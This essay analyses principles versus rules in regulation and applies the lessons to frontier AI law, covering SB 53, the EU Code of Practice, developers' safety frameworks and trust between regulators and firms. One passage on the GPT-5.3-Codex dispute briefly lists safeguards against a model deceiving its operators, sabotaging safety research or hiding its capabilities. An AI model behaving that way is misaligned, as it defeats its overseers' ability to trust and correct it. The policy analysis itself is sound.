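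They also distinguish reliability (whether inspectors agree) from validity (whether the inspectors are right). Australian inspectors checked whether residents controlled their own money by asking staff about the home's system, looking at documents, and asking residents and visitors about problems. Different inspectors reached the same answer, but a full audit might have uncovered fraud that all of them had missed. American inspectors, who systematically observed how staff gave out medicines, often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors consistently failed to detect such errors. They may have agreed with each other partly because their checks were not very thorough.

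The Australian process also lasted only about a decade, which Braithwaite and colleagues date to 1987–97. In the United States, the inconsistency appears to have persisted. Harkins argues in *The Broken Promise of OBRA '87*, a later critique of the 1987 American reforms, that decades of studies show inspections failing to produce accurate or consistent assessments.

### A theory of legal certainty

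John Braithwaite turned the nursing-home findings into a general theory in *Rules and Principles: A Theory of Legal Certainty* (2002). He argues that rules work better when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, as with a speed limit. He expects principles to give more certainty than rules when the conduct is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests, because wealthy firms can pay advisers to find a way through the exceptions in a long rulebook.

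For these complex cases, Braithwaite recommends making the principles binding and using non-binding rules to illustrate them. If a firm follows a detailed rule in a way that defeats the principle, the principle prevails. He expects still more certainty if regulators and firms also talk regularly enough to develop shared instincts about what is acceptable.

In *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, Duff endorses combining rules with principles in tax law, and more discussion among practitioners, regulators, judges and academics. But he sees a problem with punishing taxpayers on the basis of the tax authority's interpretation of an unclear law before a court has confirmed it. Discussion can produce agreement between regulators and firms, but it doesn't give the regulator's interpretation the authority of law.

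Braithwaite's theory implies that principles should suit frontier AI, which is complex, fast-changing and lucrative. The EU combines a binding duty with a voluntary code on how to meet it, which resembles what he recommends. California's SB 53 does almost the reverse. It binds developers to the detailed texts they write themselves but sets no penalty for breaching its general principle of due care.

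The nursing-home evidence is harder to apply to frontier AI. Inspectors assessed hundreds of homes against one set of standards and could check their judgment by talking to residents. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and each has its own framework. Assessors have to judge forecasts of catastrophes that have not happened, so they cannot check their judgment with the people affected. Two assessors might agree only because they rely on the same imperfect tests.

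American nursing homes are a closer parallel to SB 53. Braithwaite and colleagues describe a failing home that had to write goals into its residents' care plans and chose ones it could easily meet, such as a resident keeping food out of their purse three days a week. Two inspectors would have had no trouble agreeing on whether the home had met that goal.

### Do AI developers mean the same thing?

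The leading developers' safety frameworks share a basic structure. Each identifies capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has them. The 2025 frameworks of four companies treated biological weapons as follows. (Meta's framework also had a higher tier, for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe.)

| Developer | Capability that triggers stronger safeguards | What counts as enough protection |
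|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for people with basic relevant training to create a known threat | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Safeguards withstand persistent attempts at misuse |
| Google DeepMind | Significant help for an actor with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | A company governance body finds the safety argument adequate |
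| Meta | Significant progress toward a catastrophic scenario | The remaining risk is moderate |

All four companies worried about a model making dangerous expertise more widely available. This shared concern suggests that their safety staff form something like an interpretive community. But their descriptions of the risk rely heavily on the words "meaningful", "significant" and "substantially", so two companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it qualified. The companies' standards for safeguards differed more. Anthropic's described a property that outsiders could try to test by attacking the model, while Google DeepMind's relied on the judgment of its own officials.

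The companies also disagreed about which dangers needed a formal threshold. In 2025, OpenAI had one for cybersecurity, while Anthropic had none and said it would continue to study the risk. The same hacking ability could therefore have triggered a commitment at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

Elon Musk's company xAI promised in its August 2025 framework that its model would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Anyone with the test results can check that promise, which is an advantage over the others. But as with the count of residents at activities, the limit's value depends on whether the test measures the danger and how easily the company can improve its score without making the model safer.

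### Where the conversations take place

Much of the common structure of AI companies' safety frameworks comes from discussions outside regulatory agencies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since compiled the frameworks' common elements. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes papers on safety practice and helps its members share information about threats.

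Industry bodies had a more official role in British finance. The FSA cut its rules on money laundering to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry steering group. It also offered to "confirm" other industry guidance, so that firms could use it as a defense. The Frontier Model Forum has no such status in California. But SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so an industry body that defines the consensus may influence what the law comes to mean.

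The drafting of the European Code of Practice was more open. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on successive drafts. This gave people from companies, universities and civil society a common vocabulary before the duties took effect. But the participants did not have equal access. Model providers had their own workshops with the experts, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that this favored the large companies.

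Companies that signed the Code can continue the discussion in a task force chaired by the European AI Office. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The task force could become a forum where firms and a supervisor compare cases and come to agree on what the principles mean, provided they discuss actual decisions about models. If they discuss only procedure, they may end up agreeing only on what a good document looks like.

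OpenAI wanted California to rely on this European process. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), proposed that the state treat developers as compliant if they signed the Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that such agencies could carry out tests that a state could not, including those that need national security expertise. The proposal would have reduced the risk of conflicting interpretations, but it would also have left California with little say in what safety required, and a developer could sign the Code without following it. SB 53 as enacted does not treat signing the Code as compliance.

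### The people who move, and the people outside

People carry interpretations with them when they change jobs. In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a detailed guide to implementing SB 53. It covers matters such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. By publication, one of its 13 authors had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives those reports, and another to Anthropic. Two more had joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and a member of the advisory group had gone to OpenAI.

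Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the author now at Anthropic, had also co-led the 2025 California report whose "trust but verify" approach the law follows. Marta Ziosi had been a vice-chair in drafting the European Code. When a developer and an official disagree about a framework, it should help that people on both sides have worked through the same problems together. Few people understand the subject well enough to do this work, so some will inevitably move between these institutions.

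Ford's warning about groupthink in finance applies here too. People who share training, colleagues and future employers can agree too easily, even if nobody acts improperly, because they rarely discuss assumptions they all share.

Most of the people whom a catastrophe would harm are outside the group. Australia's negotiations over nursing homes included unions and consumer organizations, and inspectors then consulted residents. The AI laws give nobody a role like the residents'. The public can read a published framework, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to consult them about what "severe" or "acceptable" should mean, or to reply if they object. Outsiders who want to dispute an interpretation must do so publicly, after the company has acted.

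### GPT-5.3-Codex: one sentence, two readings

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made such a challenge in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. In the system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI was more cautious, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but was treating it as High and activating the associated safeguards.

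The dispute was over which safeguards those were. OpenAI had measures against people misusing the model for hacking, including automated monitoring and restrictions on who could use its most advanced capabilities. But its framework also describes safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that high cybersecurity capability also triggered this second group of safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. If so, the company had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53.

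OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the text. The company called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the system card that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal safety group and other experts had confirmed this. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

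OpenAI's reading makes sense if one interprets the safeguards by their purpose, because a model that can hack but cannot pursue a plan for long is less likely to cause serious harm on its own initiative. Regulators often reason this way, and a supervisor might have accepted the argument. The watchdog started from the wording of a public promise, as many lawyers would. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

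The Midas Project also argued that even if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. The company had time to do so. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had predicted that its models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future", and SB 53 would have let it amend the framework first. OpenAI instead explained the text in the system card for the model in dispute, which invited the suspicion that it had chosen the reading to fit the release.

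The two sides also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. The watchdog argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked it, since an earlier and less capable model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Better drafting could have settled whether autonomy mattered, but the two sides needed a shared view of what the tests show to settle whether the model had it.

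California had no supervisor that OpenAI could have asked about the question before the release. When Nolan reported on the dispute on February 10, no authority had publicly decided which reading was right. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

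## Why do principles harden into informal rules?

OpenAI and the Midas Project could each defend a reading of the framework because no authority had settled its meaning. Most firms dislike that kind of uncertainty. They ask the regulator for an answer, copy practices that haven't gotten other firms into trouble, and avoid anything unusual. After a few years, guidance, precedent and habit can harden a principle into an informal rule, so that a duty still broad on paper has a narrow meaning that everyone in the industry knows.

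### From a principle to a checklist

The FSA's principle that firms must treat customers fairly shows how this happens. Firms wanted to know what fairness required. In Black's account, each side thought the other should do more of the work, since firms don't want to do the regulator's job and regulators don't want to become unpaid consultants. The FSA ended up providing a great deal of guidance. It set six goals, including advice that suits the customer's circumstances and no unreasonable barriers to switching products or making a claim, and added detail in case studies, speeches and policy papers.

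The FSA wanted firms to devise their own systems for meeting these goals. But a compliance officer who has to prove that their firm is fair will find it easier to copy a published example than to defend an original method. Consultants, including Deloitte, PwC and some smaller specialists, made copying easier still by selling compliance systems, training and outside verification. Because a fairly small group of advisers worked for many firms, they spread each firm's practices anonymously to its competitors. Black mentions anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought the latest and most expensive models. Her account of firms converging is a reasonable inference, since nobody had yet studied in detail how firms were carrying out the initiative.

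Penalties also make a principle more specific, because each one shows that the principle covers a particular kind of conduct. After the Citigroup case, traders knew that a duty of care and diligence covered flooding the bond markets with sell orders.

Common practice then becomes the safest choice. The FSA called the industry guidance it confirmed a "shield" and not a "sword", meaning that it would not penalize a firm merely for departing from it. But a firm that followed the guidance had a defense if its customers suffered anyway, while a firm that tried something better and failed had to justify its own judgment. Lawyers could reasonably advise a firm against departing from the guidance even though nobody had prohibited it.

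### Why people prefer a narrow meaning

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argued in 2003 that rules and standards (his word for principles) become more alike as people use them. People make exceptions to rules when the result would be absurd, as the Chicago nursing-home inspector did with the shared toilet, and they add tests and numbers to standards, like the London exchange's 10% rule of thumb. *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (Schauer, 2005) links this hardening of standards to the burden of choosing, since people who face too many options often look for ways to limit them. If he is right, principles would harden even if nobody feared punishment, because a supervisor with complete freedom would still want a rule of thumb after many cases.

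Fear of liability makes firms more cautious. Schwarcz (2009), in *The ‘Principles’ Paradox*, argues that people who face unpredictable liability will probably follow the most conservative interpretation of a principle, especially if they are rich enough to be worth suing. For example, if a borrower defaults, American law requires a bank that is trustee for the bondholders to act as a prudent person would. Waiting to sell the collateral may be wise, but the bondholders may sue if prices fall in the meantime, so the bank has a strong incentive to do whatever is easiest to defend. The principle then works like an unintended rule whose merits no legislator ever considered. Schwarcz proposes protecting people who exercise their judgment in good faith, much as Black and her co-authors had suggested in 2007.

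Schwarcz's examples involve duties that courts apply. Black sees no reason why firms would be less cautious when a regulator applies the duties, and suspects they may be more cautious, because lawyers find regulators harder to predict than courts. This caution and the copying that consultants encourage account for her compliance paradox.

### Why regulators become cautious too

From the late 1980s, British salespeople persuaded many people to leave good workplace pensions for worse private ones. The Securities and Investments Board later made firms review these sales, relying on broad requirements to know the customer and give suitable advice. Critics accused it of changing the law after the event, because firms had sold pensions this way for years without regulatory action. The board went ahead anyway, which Black attributes to its determination and, to some extent, political support. With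 less of either, a regulator might leave such conduct alone even if it could count as a breach.

Political support matters because much regulation prohibits conduct that few people consider plainly immoral. Black draws on Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, who describes a "compliance trap". When firms contest tough enforcement and the regulator lacks political support for the moral seriousness of the law, it softens its approach to avoid conflict. Principles are especially vulnerable because they work only if firms accept the regulator's authority to interpret them. A regulator without that authority may pursue only the breaches that nobody disputes, and the principle will come to mean little more than what the industry already does.

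Harsh enforcement can also harden a principle. Under Black's enforcement paradox, firms that fear punishment demand detailed rules, and if the regulator supplies them, the regime may come to resemble the one it replaced.

### Is hardening a failure?

Hardening is harmful when the informal rule outlasts the reasons for it. In 1830, a Massachusetts court told trustees to invest as prudent men manage their own affairs. Gordon's *The Puzzling Persistence of the Constrained Prudent Man Rule* asks how this flexible standard came to discourage trustees from making investments that prudent investors regularly favored. In the century after the ruling, courts and legal treatises attached a list of disapproved investments to the standard. A trustee who bought one of them risked personal liability, even if the investment made the whole portfolio safer.

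Hardening a principle into a rule can also remove useful variation in behavior. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue in *On the Virtues of Simple Standards* that a vague standard can produce such variation even if officials apply it in a simple way. People hold different beliefs about what the standard requires, and those beliefs can correlate with what the law would ideally ask of them. A broker with elderly customers, for instance, may assume that fairness requires more of it than of a broker who serves hedge funds. Once both know the exact rule, they have less reason to behave differently.

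Almendares and Gilbert (2025) argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that standards can increase compliance by obscuring the state's capacity to enforce the law. A firm that breaks a clear rule without consequences learns something about that capacity. If the duty is vague, the firm can't tell whether the regulator missed its conduct or approved of it. This might help a regulator with few staff, but it is an awkward reason for a government to keep its laws vague.

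But hardening lets firms find out in advance what the regulator will accept, which also matters when a court has to decide whether a penalty is fair. It can also make treatment more equal if the regulator publishes its interpretation. A large bank that talks to its supervisor every week can learn how the FSA interprets a vague duty, while a small broker that deals with a call center may have to guess. If the interpretation hardens but the FSA doesn't publish it, the bank keeps its advantage.

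Hardening is often an improvement, provided somebody chooses the rule, publishes it and can change it. The main problem with the rule that constrained American trustees was that it was hard to change. No agency was responsible for it, and most states didn't replace it until the 1990s or later.

### A plan for moving from principles to rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose hardening the regulation of frontier AI deliberately. Governments would begin with broad duties, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and make them more specific as best practices emerged. Like Cunningham, the researchers consider each requirement separately. They use four questions to decide how specific it should be:

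| Question | What favors a specific rule | Their answer for frontier AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How well do people understand the risks? | Experts agree on how harm would occur and can predict it | Poorly, and the risks are changing quickly |
| Is it clear what conduct would reduce them? | Best practices exist and don't depend much on context | Often not, because many safety practices are new |
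| How important is legal certainty? | Firms need it, for example to make long-term investments | Less important, because the few large developers can handle uncertainty |
| Do firms' incentives match the public interest? | They diverge, so firms may interpret a principle in their own favor | They diverge, but firms might also exploit loopholes in rules, so close oversight is needed either way |

Four more questions help decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the details: who has the expertise, how often the requirement will need updating, whose incentives match the public interest, and whether a higher authority can oversee the chosen body. A regulator might hesitate to delegate to a standards body if industry dominates it, its process is opaque and the regulator can't take the power back.

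Schuett and colleagues applied their questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023, and concluded that most requirements should stay fairly abstract at first. To prevent misuse, for example, a standards body could set a target for how well models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat their safeguards) without prescribing a technique. Reporting requirements could already be more specific, because governments could list the information they wanted. SB 53 fits this advice fairly well, since its disclosure duties are among its most precise provisions.

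The plan demands much more of regulators than California's law does. They would need the power to obtain information, perhaps including a "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) before each new system is deployed. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Regulators would also need the power to correct inadequate practices and, eventually, enough expertise to recognize them without outside help. Independent organizations would test models and check whether developers had followed their policies. Broad duties are easier to enact than this oversight, but a state that enacts only the duties will have trouble learning enough to write good rules later. Among the states, New York comes closest to a planned shift from principles to rules, because its new office can adopt regulations and a pending bill would set a deadline for minimum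 standards.

Much depends on the researchers' assumption that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can specify them. This is plausible, since an official may notice a flaw in a safety case that they could never have written. But an official who can't tell what a test proves will struggle to judge practices as well as to specify them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, and a regulator would have faced the same problem.

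American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction. Because the military had created the technology, officials initially knew more than the industry and could write specific requirements for power plants. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed that these requirements could not prevent a major failure, and critics considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved toward principles, which it could do because the requirements were its own. A regulator that deliberately turns a principle into a rule can reverse the change if the rule turns out to be wrong.

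### What has hardened in AI regulation?

The format of safety frameworks hardened first, and companies had largely settled it before any legislature required a framework. Anthropic published the earliest one in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, and note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

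In Europe, the Code of Practice has nearly become the expected minimum. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests that providers who don't sign the Code compare their own measures with it, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Following the Code is the easiest defense, as following the FSA's confirmed guidance was. Under the AI Act, the Code is a temporary arrangement until European standards bodies produce a harmonized standard, and developers who follow that standard would be legally presumed to comply. The hardening is therefore planned, but so far the Code has fixed the procedure more firmly than the level of safety, because signatories still set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

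Developers can lower that level by revising their frameworks. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause development or deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. In Version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment and turned a promise of security against state-level thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The company kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on overall risk and a public list of non-binding safety goals.

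Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI at first disliked the new version, but came to think that admitting the constraints was better than retaining a promise the company would not keep. They worry, though, that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding the new reporting. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

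Companies can also raise the standard. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, while OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival lacked comparable ones. Both companies used their competitors' practice as a benchmark, which can rise or fall. It can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was in place by July 8.

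These revisions may not change what California can enforce, because Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework" and the company has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Anthropic probably needed the second document because version 3.0 of the policy no longer covers nuclear weapons or hacking, and SB 53 includes both in its definition of catastrophic risk. California's law therefore prevents a developer from dropping a required topic but not from weakening its promises on that topic.

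This creates an unusual version of Schwarcz's paradox. A bank that fears liability has to behave more cautiously, but a developer under SB 53 can promise less in its binding document and put its more ambitious goals in a voluntary one. The law's ban on misleading statements might still apply to the latter.

California has not yet decided how detailed a framework must be. In their Carnegie guide, Ziosi and colleagues expect such early choices to affect for years how the state manages risk. If officials accept frameworks with little detail at first, developers could later object that stricter treatment is retrospective, as the pension firms did.

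Developers may also write a common minimum standard themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies promised in September 2026 to adopt "robust internal controls" and independent audits, and someone will have to decide what counts as robust. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three developers plan to launch a safety standards body with no government oversight by early 2027.

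*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. But the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Without a similar supervisor, an AI standards body would have much of the industry dominance that Schuett and colleagues warn about. Its standards could still gain legal weight in California because SB 53 refers to industry consensus. A common standard would at least be harder for one company to lower on its own.

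## Can regulators and firms trust each other before the regime has built trust?

A regulator that lets an industry body define good practice has to trust the industry not to choose whatever suits it, and a company that discloses weaknesses in its controls to a regulator has to trust the regulator not to penalize every admission. Black thought that principles could help build this trust but could not work until much of it already existed. She considered this the ultimate paradox of principles-based regulation, partly because trust could help resolve many of the other paradoxes.

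### Why a new regime lacks the trust it needs

Black states the paradox briefly. Spelled out, the argument has roughly four premises:

1. A broad principle guides conduct only if the firm and the regulator can settle what it requires in particular cases.
2. To settle this, both have to take risks. The firm must disclose its doubts and failures, and the regulator must leave the firm to make decisions that officials can't check one by one.
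3. Neither will take these risks without expecting the other to behave well.
4. They can learn to expect this only by working together under the principle.

If all four premises are true, a new regime can't get started. The fourth is the easiest to doubt, because people can bring trust from earlier dealings. The FSA had supervised many of its firms for years before it promoted principles-based regulation in 2007, but New York's new office will have no such history with frontier developers. The third premise is also too strong if it means that trust is all or nothing, since two cautious parties can begin with small risks.

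It helps to separate three things that each side might trust the other to have:

| | The regulator expects the firm to | The firm expects the regulator to |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Recognize dangers and build controls that work | Know the business well enough to tell a reasonable judgment from a careless one |
| Good faith | Pursue the purpose of the duty and report bad news | Use what it learns to reduce harm, and not to win headlines |
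| Predictability | Do what it said it would do, or give warning of a change | Treat similar mistakes alike, and not punish what it has already accepted |

An official may admire a developer's engineers and still doubt that its executives will listen to them. A developer may believe an official is honest but expect the next administration to reverse every decision. Hiring better technical staff would help a regulator that firms consider incompetent, but would do little for one they consider unpredictable.

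### Does trust improve compliance?

Firms might take advantage of a regulator that trusts them. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) examined this concern using inspections of 410 Australian nursing homes and interviews with their directors. Compliance improved after inspections in which managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. The paper concluded that regulators should try dialogue and trust first, and become more punitive if a firm abuses that trust.

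The finding is encouraging, but the causation is uncertain. Inspectors showed more distrust toward homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of declining into poor care, and some of those homes might have deteriorated however the inspectors treated them.

*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996), from the same project, examined which aspects of managers' treatment by inspectors predicted better compliance. It measured compliance by a home's total score on the 31 standards at a second inspection, after allowing for its score at the first. Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The researchers asked directors whether inspectors had been consistent, impartial and respectful of their rights, whether directors could get mistakes corrected, and whether they had any control over the process. Only control predicted improvement.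 Control meant that inspectors had let managers put their case and had taken notice of it, which 71% of directors agreed they had. Consistency, the nearest thing in the study to predictable treatment, did not significantly predict improvement. However, the researchers asked these questions after the second inspection, so a good result may have left managers feeling that inspectors had listened to them.

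Resentment matters because a company can act on it in ways that hurt other people. The head of an American nursing-home trade association told the researchers that homes would recover a fine they thought unfair by cutting spending on residents' food.

None of this means regulators should overlook violations. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* sorted the Australian inspection teams by their attitudes. Compliance rose after visits by teams that believed in expressing clear disapproval and then accepting the home back into good standing. It fell by about the same amount after visits by teams that tended to stigmatize offenders. The results for homes with tolerant, understanding inspectors were in between.

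Trust in the regulator seems to matter too. In *‘Trust me, I’m the taxman’*, Murphy surveyed 2,301 Australians accused of tax avoidance and argues that threats can produce the opposite of the behavior the authority wants, and that trust is just as important for compliance. But an accusation can destroy trust, so a survey of people in dispute with the authority can't easily separate cause from effect.

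A regulator may also trust the wrong people in a firm. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair found that one company's mines applied the same safety systems differently, and that trust between workers and managers helped explain why. An official who deals only with an AI developer's policy staff could likewise form a good opinion of the company that its researchers don't share.

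### When trust turns into capture

Regulators who get to know an industry well may start to serve it, which scholars call capture. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) found three distinct forms of capture among Australian nursing-home inspectors: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the problems that homes faced in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted identification and sympathy, but having worked there before did not.

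More recently, Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* traced the careers of 1.9 million people in top corporate positions and found that one in three American public companies employed a former regulator. Companies more prone to cheating received fewer fines after hiring one. The former officials might have improved these companies' conduct or known how to avoid fines.

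Some agencies rotate inspectors so that they don't become too friendly with firms. But new inspectors have to learn each firm's business again, and the shared understanding that principles require takes time to develop. For frontier AI, the nursing-home findings suggest that officials who hope to work for a developer are a greater concern than officials who used to work for one. With so few experts available, a waiting period before officials can join a regulated company would probably do less damage than a ban on agencies hiring from the industry.

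### Creative compliance

A firm can also keep to the letter of a duty while defeating its purpose. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied British tax and accounting, called this "creative compliance". For example, a company could hide debt by borrowing through a second company that it controlled but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. This kept the debt out of the group's accounts without breaking a rule. McBarnet and Whelan saw broad principles as a possible remedy, but warned that firms would press for narrower definitions they could plan around.

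Trust is a poor defense against creative compliance, because the firm does exactly what it literally promised. A regulator that withdraws its trust only after a breach may never find one. California's SB 53 seems vulnerable because it requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, so a company could present a large improvement as a series of minor updates. California's regulator can't object to the series as a whole, though one that could enforce a general duty of care might.

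Firms can miss the purpose of a duty without trying to evade it. Braithwaite and colleagues call it "ritualism" when people follow approved procedures but have lost sight of what they are for, and regulators are prone to it too. The inspectors of the American home with the trivial care-plan goals thought it should probably close, but they took only weak action because a lawyer had recently given them such a hard time over another home.

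### Have AI developers kept their promises?

Frontier developers made public promises before any law bound them, so regulators have some evidence on whether to trust them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

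The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, and doing so also helps to sell the models. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

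A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. In other respects the scoring was generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they didn't make any. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

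The wording of the commitments also made it hard to tell whether they had been kept, which makes it harder for regulators to build trust. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, when guessing would have produced agreement on about half. By a rough calculation, that gives a kappa of about 0.5, compared with at least 0.77 for the Australian inspectors judging whether a nursing home was homelike. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as a promise to "advance" privacy.

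The Seoul commitments of 2024 were more demanding. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Four more companies later joined the original 16. The frameworks were due by February 2025, when The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the commitment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies, including all three Chinese ones, still had not published a framework by that November.

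The frameworks that did appear varied in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria. The median score was about 18%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score shows that a company is far from mature safety management, not that it broke its promises. But the researchers also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

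Developers have been inconsistent about documentation too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what developers had published by that July. Google DeepMind's model card gave eight pages to severe risks and half a page to outside evaluations, while another developer's 22-page technical report contained nothing on safety evaluations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that developers rarely update their documents after a major change to a model. Agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have even less documentation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers identified 13 agents with very high autonomy, and that developers had disclosed safety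 evaluations for only four.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, published new grades for AI companies from its panel of reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are expert judgments collected by an organization with a strong position on the subject. The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous, which is more important than the grades and easier to check.

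Given this record, regulators have more reason to trust the leading developers' competence than their predictability. The companies mostly kept promises that were easy to keep or commercially useful, and abandoned the one that would have burdened them most. They may have abandoned it in good faith, but a regulator relying on that promise would still have lost the protection it offered.

### Starting with a little trust

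One way out of the paradox is to start with small promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a document on time. A developer that keeps missing easy deadlines gives the regulator an early warning. But meeting them is weak evidence that the developer would hold back a profitable model. A better test would require some sacrifice, such as delaying a launch by two weeks to finish an agreed evaluation.

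Third-party checks reduce the need to take a company's word, but they depend on access. According to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, while testing of GPT-4o began about two and a half months before launch. Even these figures can mislead, because testers who get access a week before launch may not have the whole week to work, and the version they test may differ from the one the company releases. Heimer, in *When Regulation Travels*, also argues that elaborate verification systems may reinforce existing advantages, because the rules that regulators enforce have built-in biases. In AI, a company with a large compliance department might look more trustworthy than a careful competitor with a small one.

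The regulator can also offer trust provisionally and withdraw it after a breach. This is the logic of responsive enforcement, part of the theory of responsive regulation that John Braithwaite developed with Ian Ayres. Scott explains in *The Regulatory State and Beyond* that the regulator should also relent once a firm complies. The regulator learns from firms' responses which are conscientious and which comply only when it is profitable, so it doesn't need to know this in advance.

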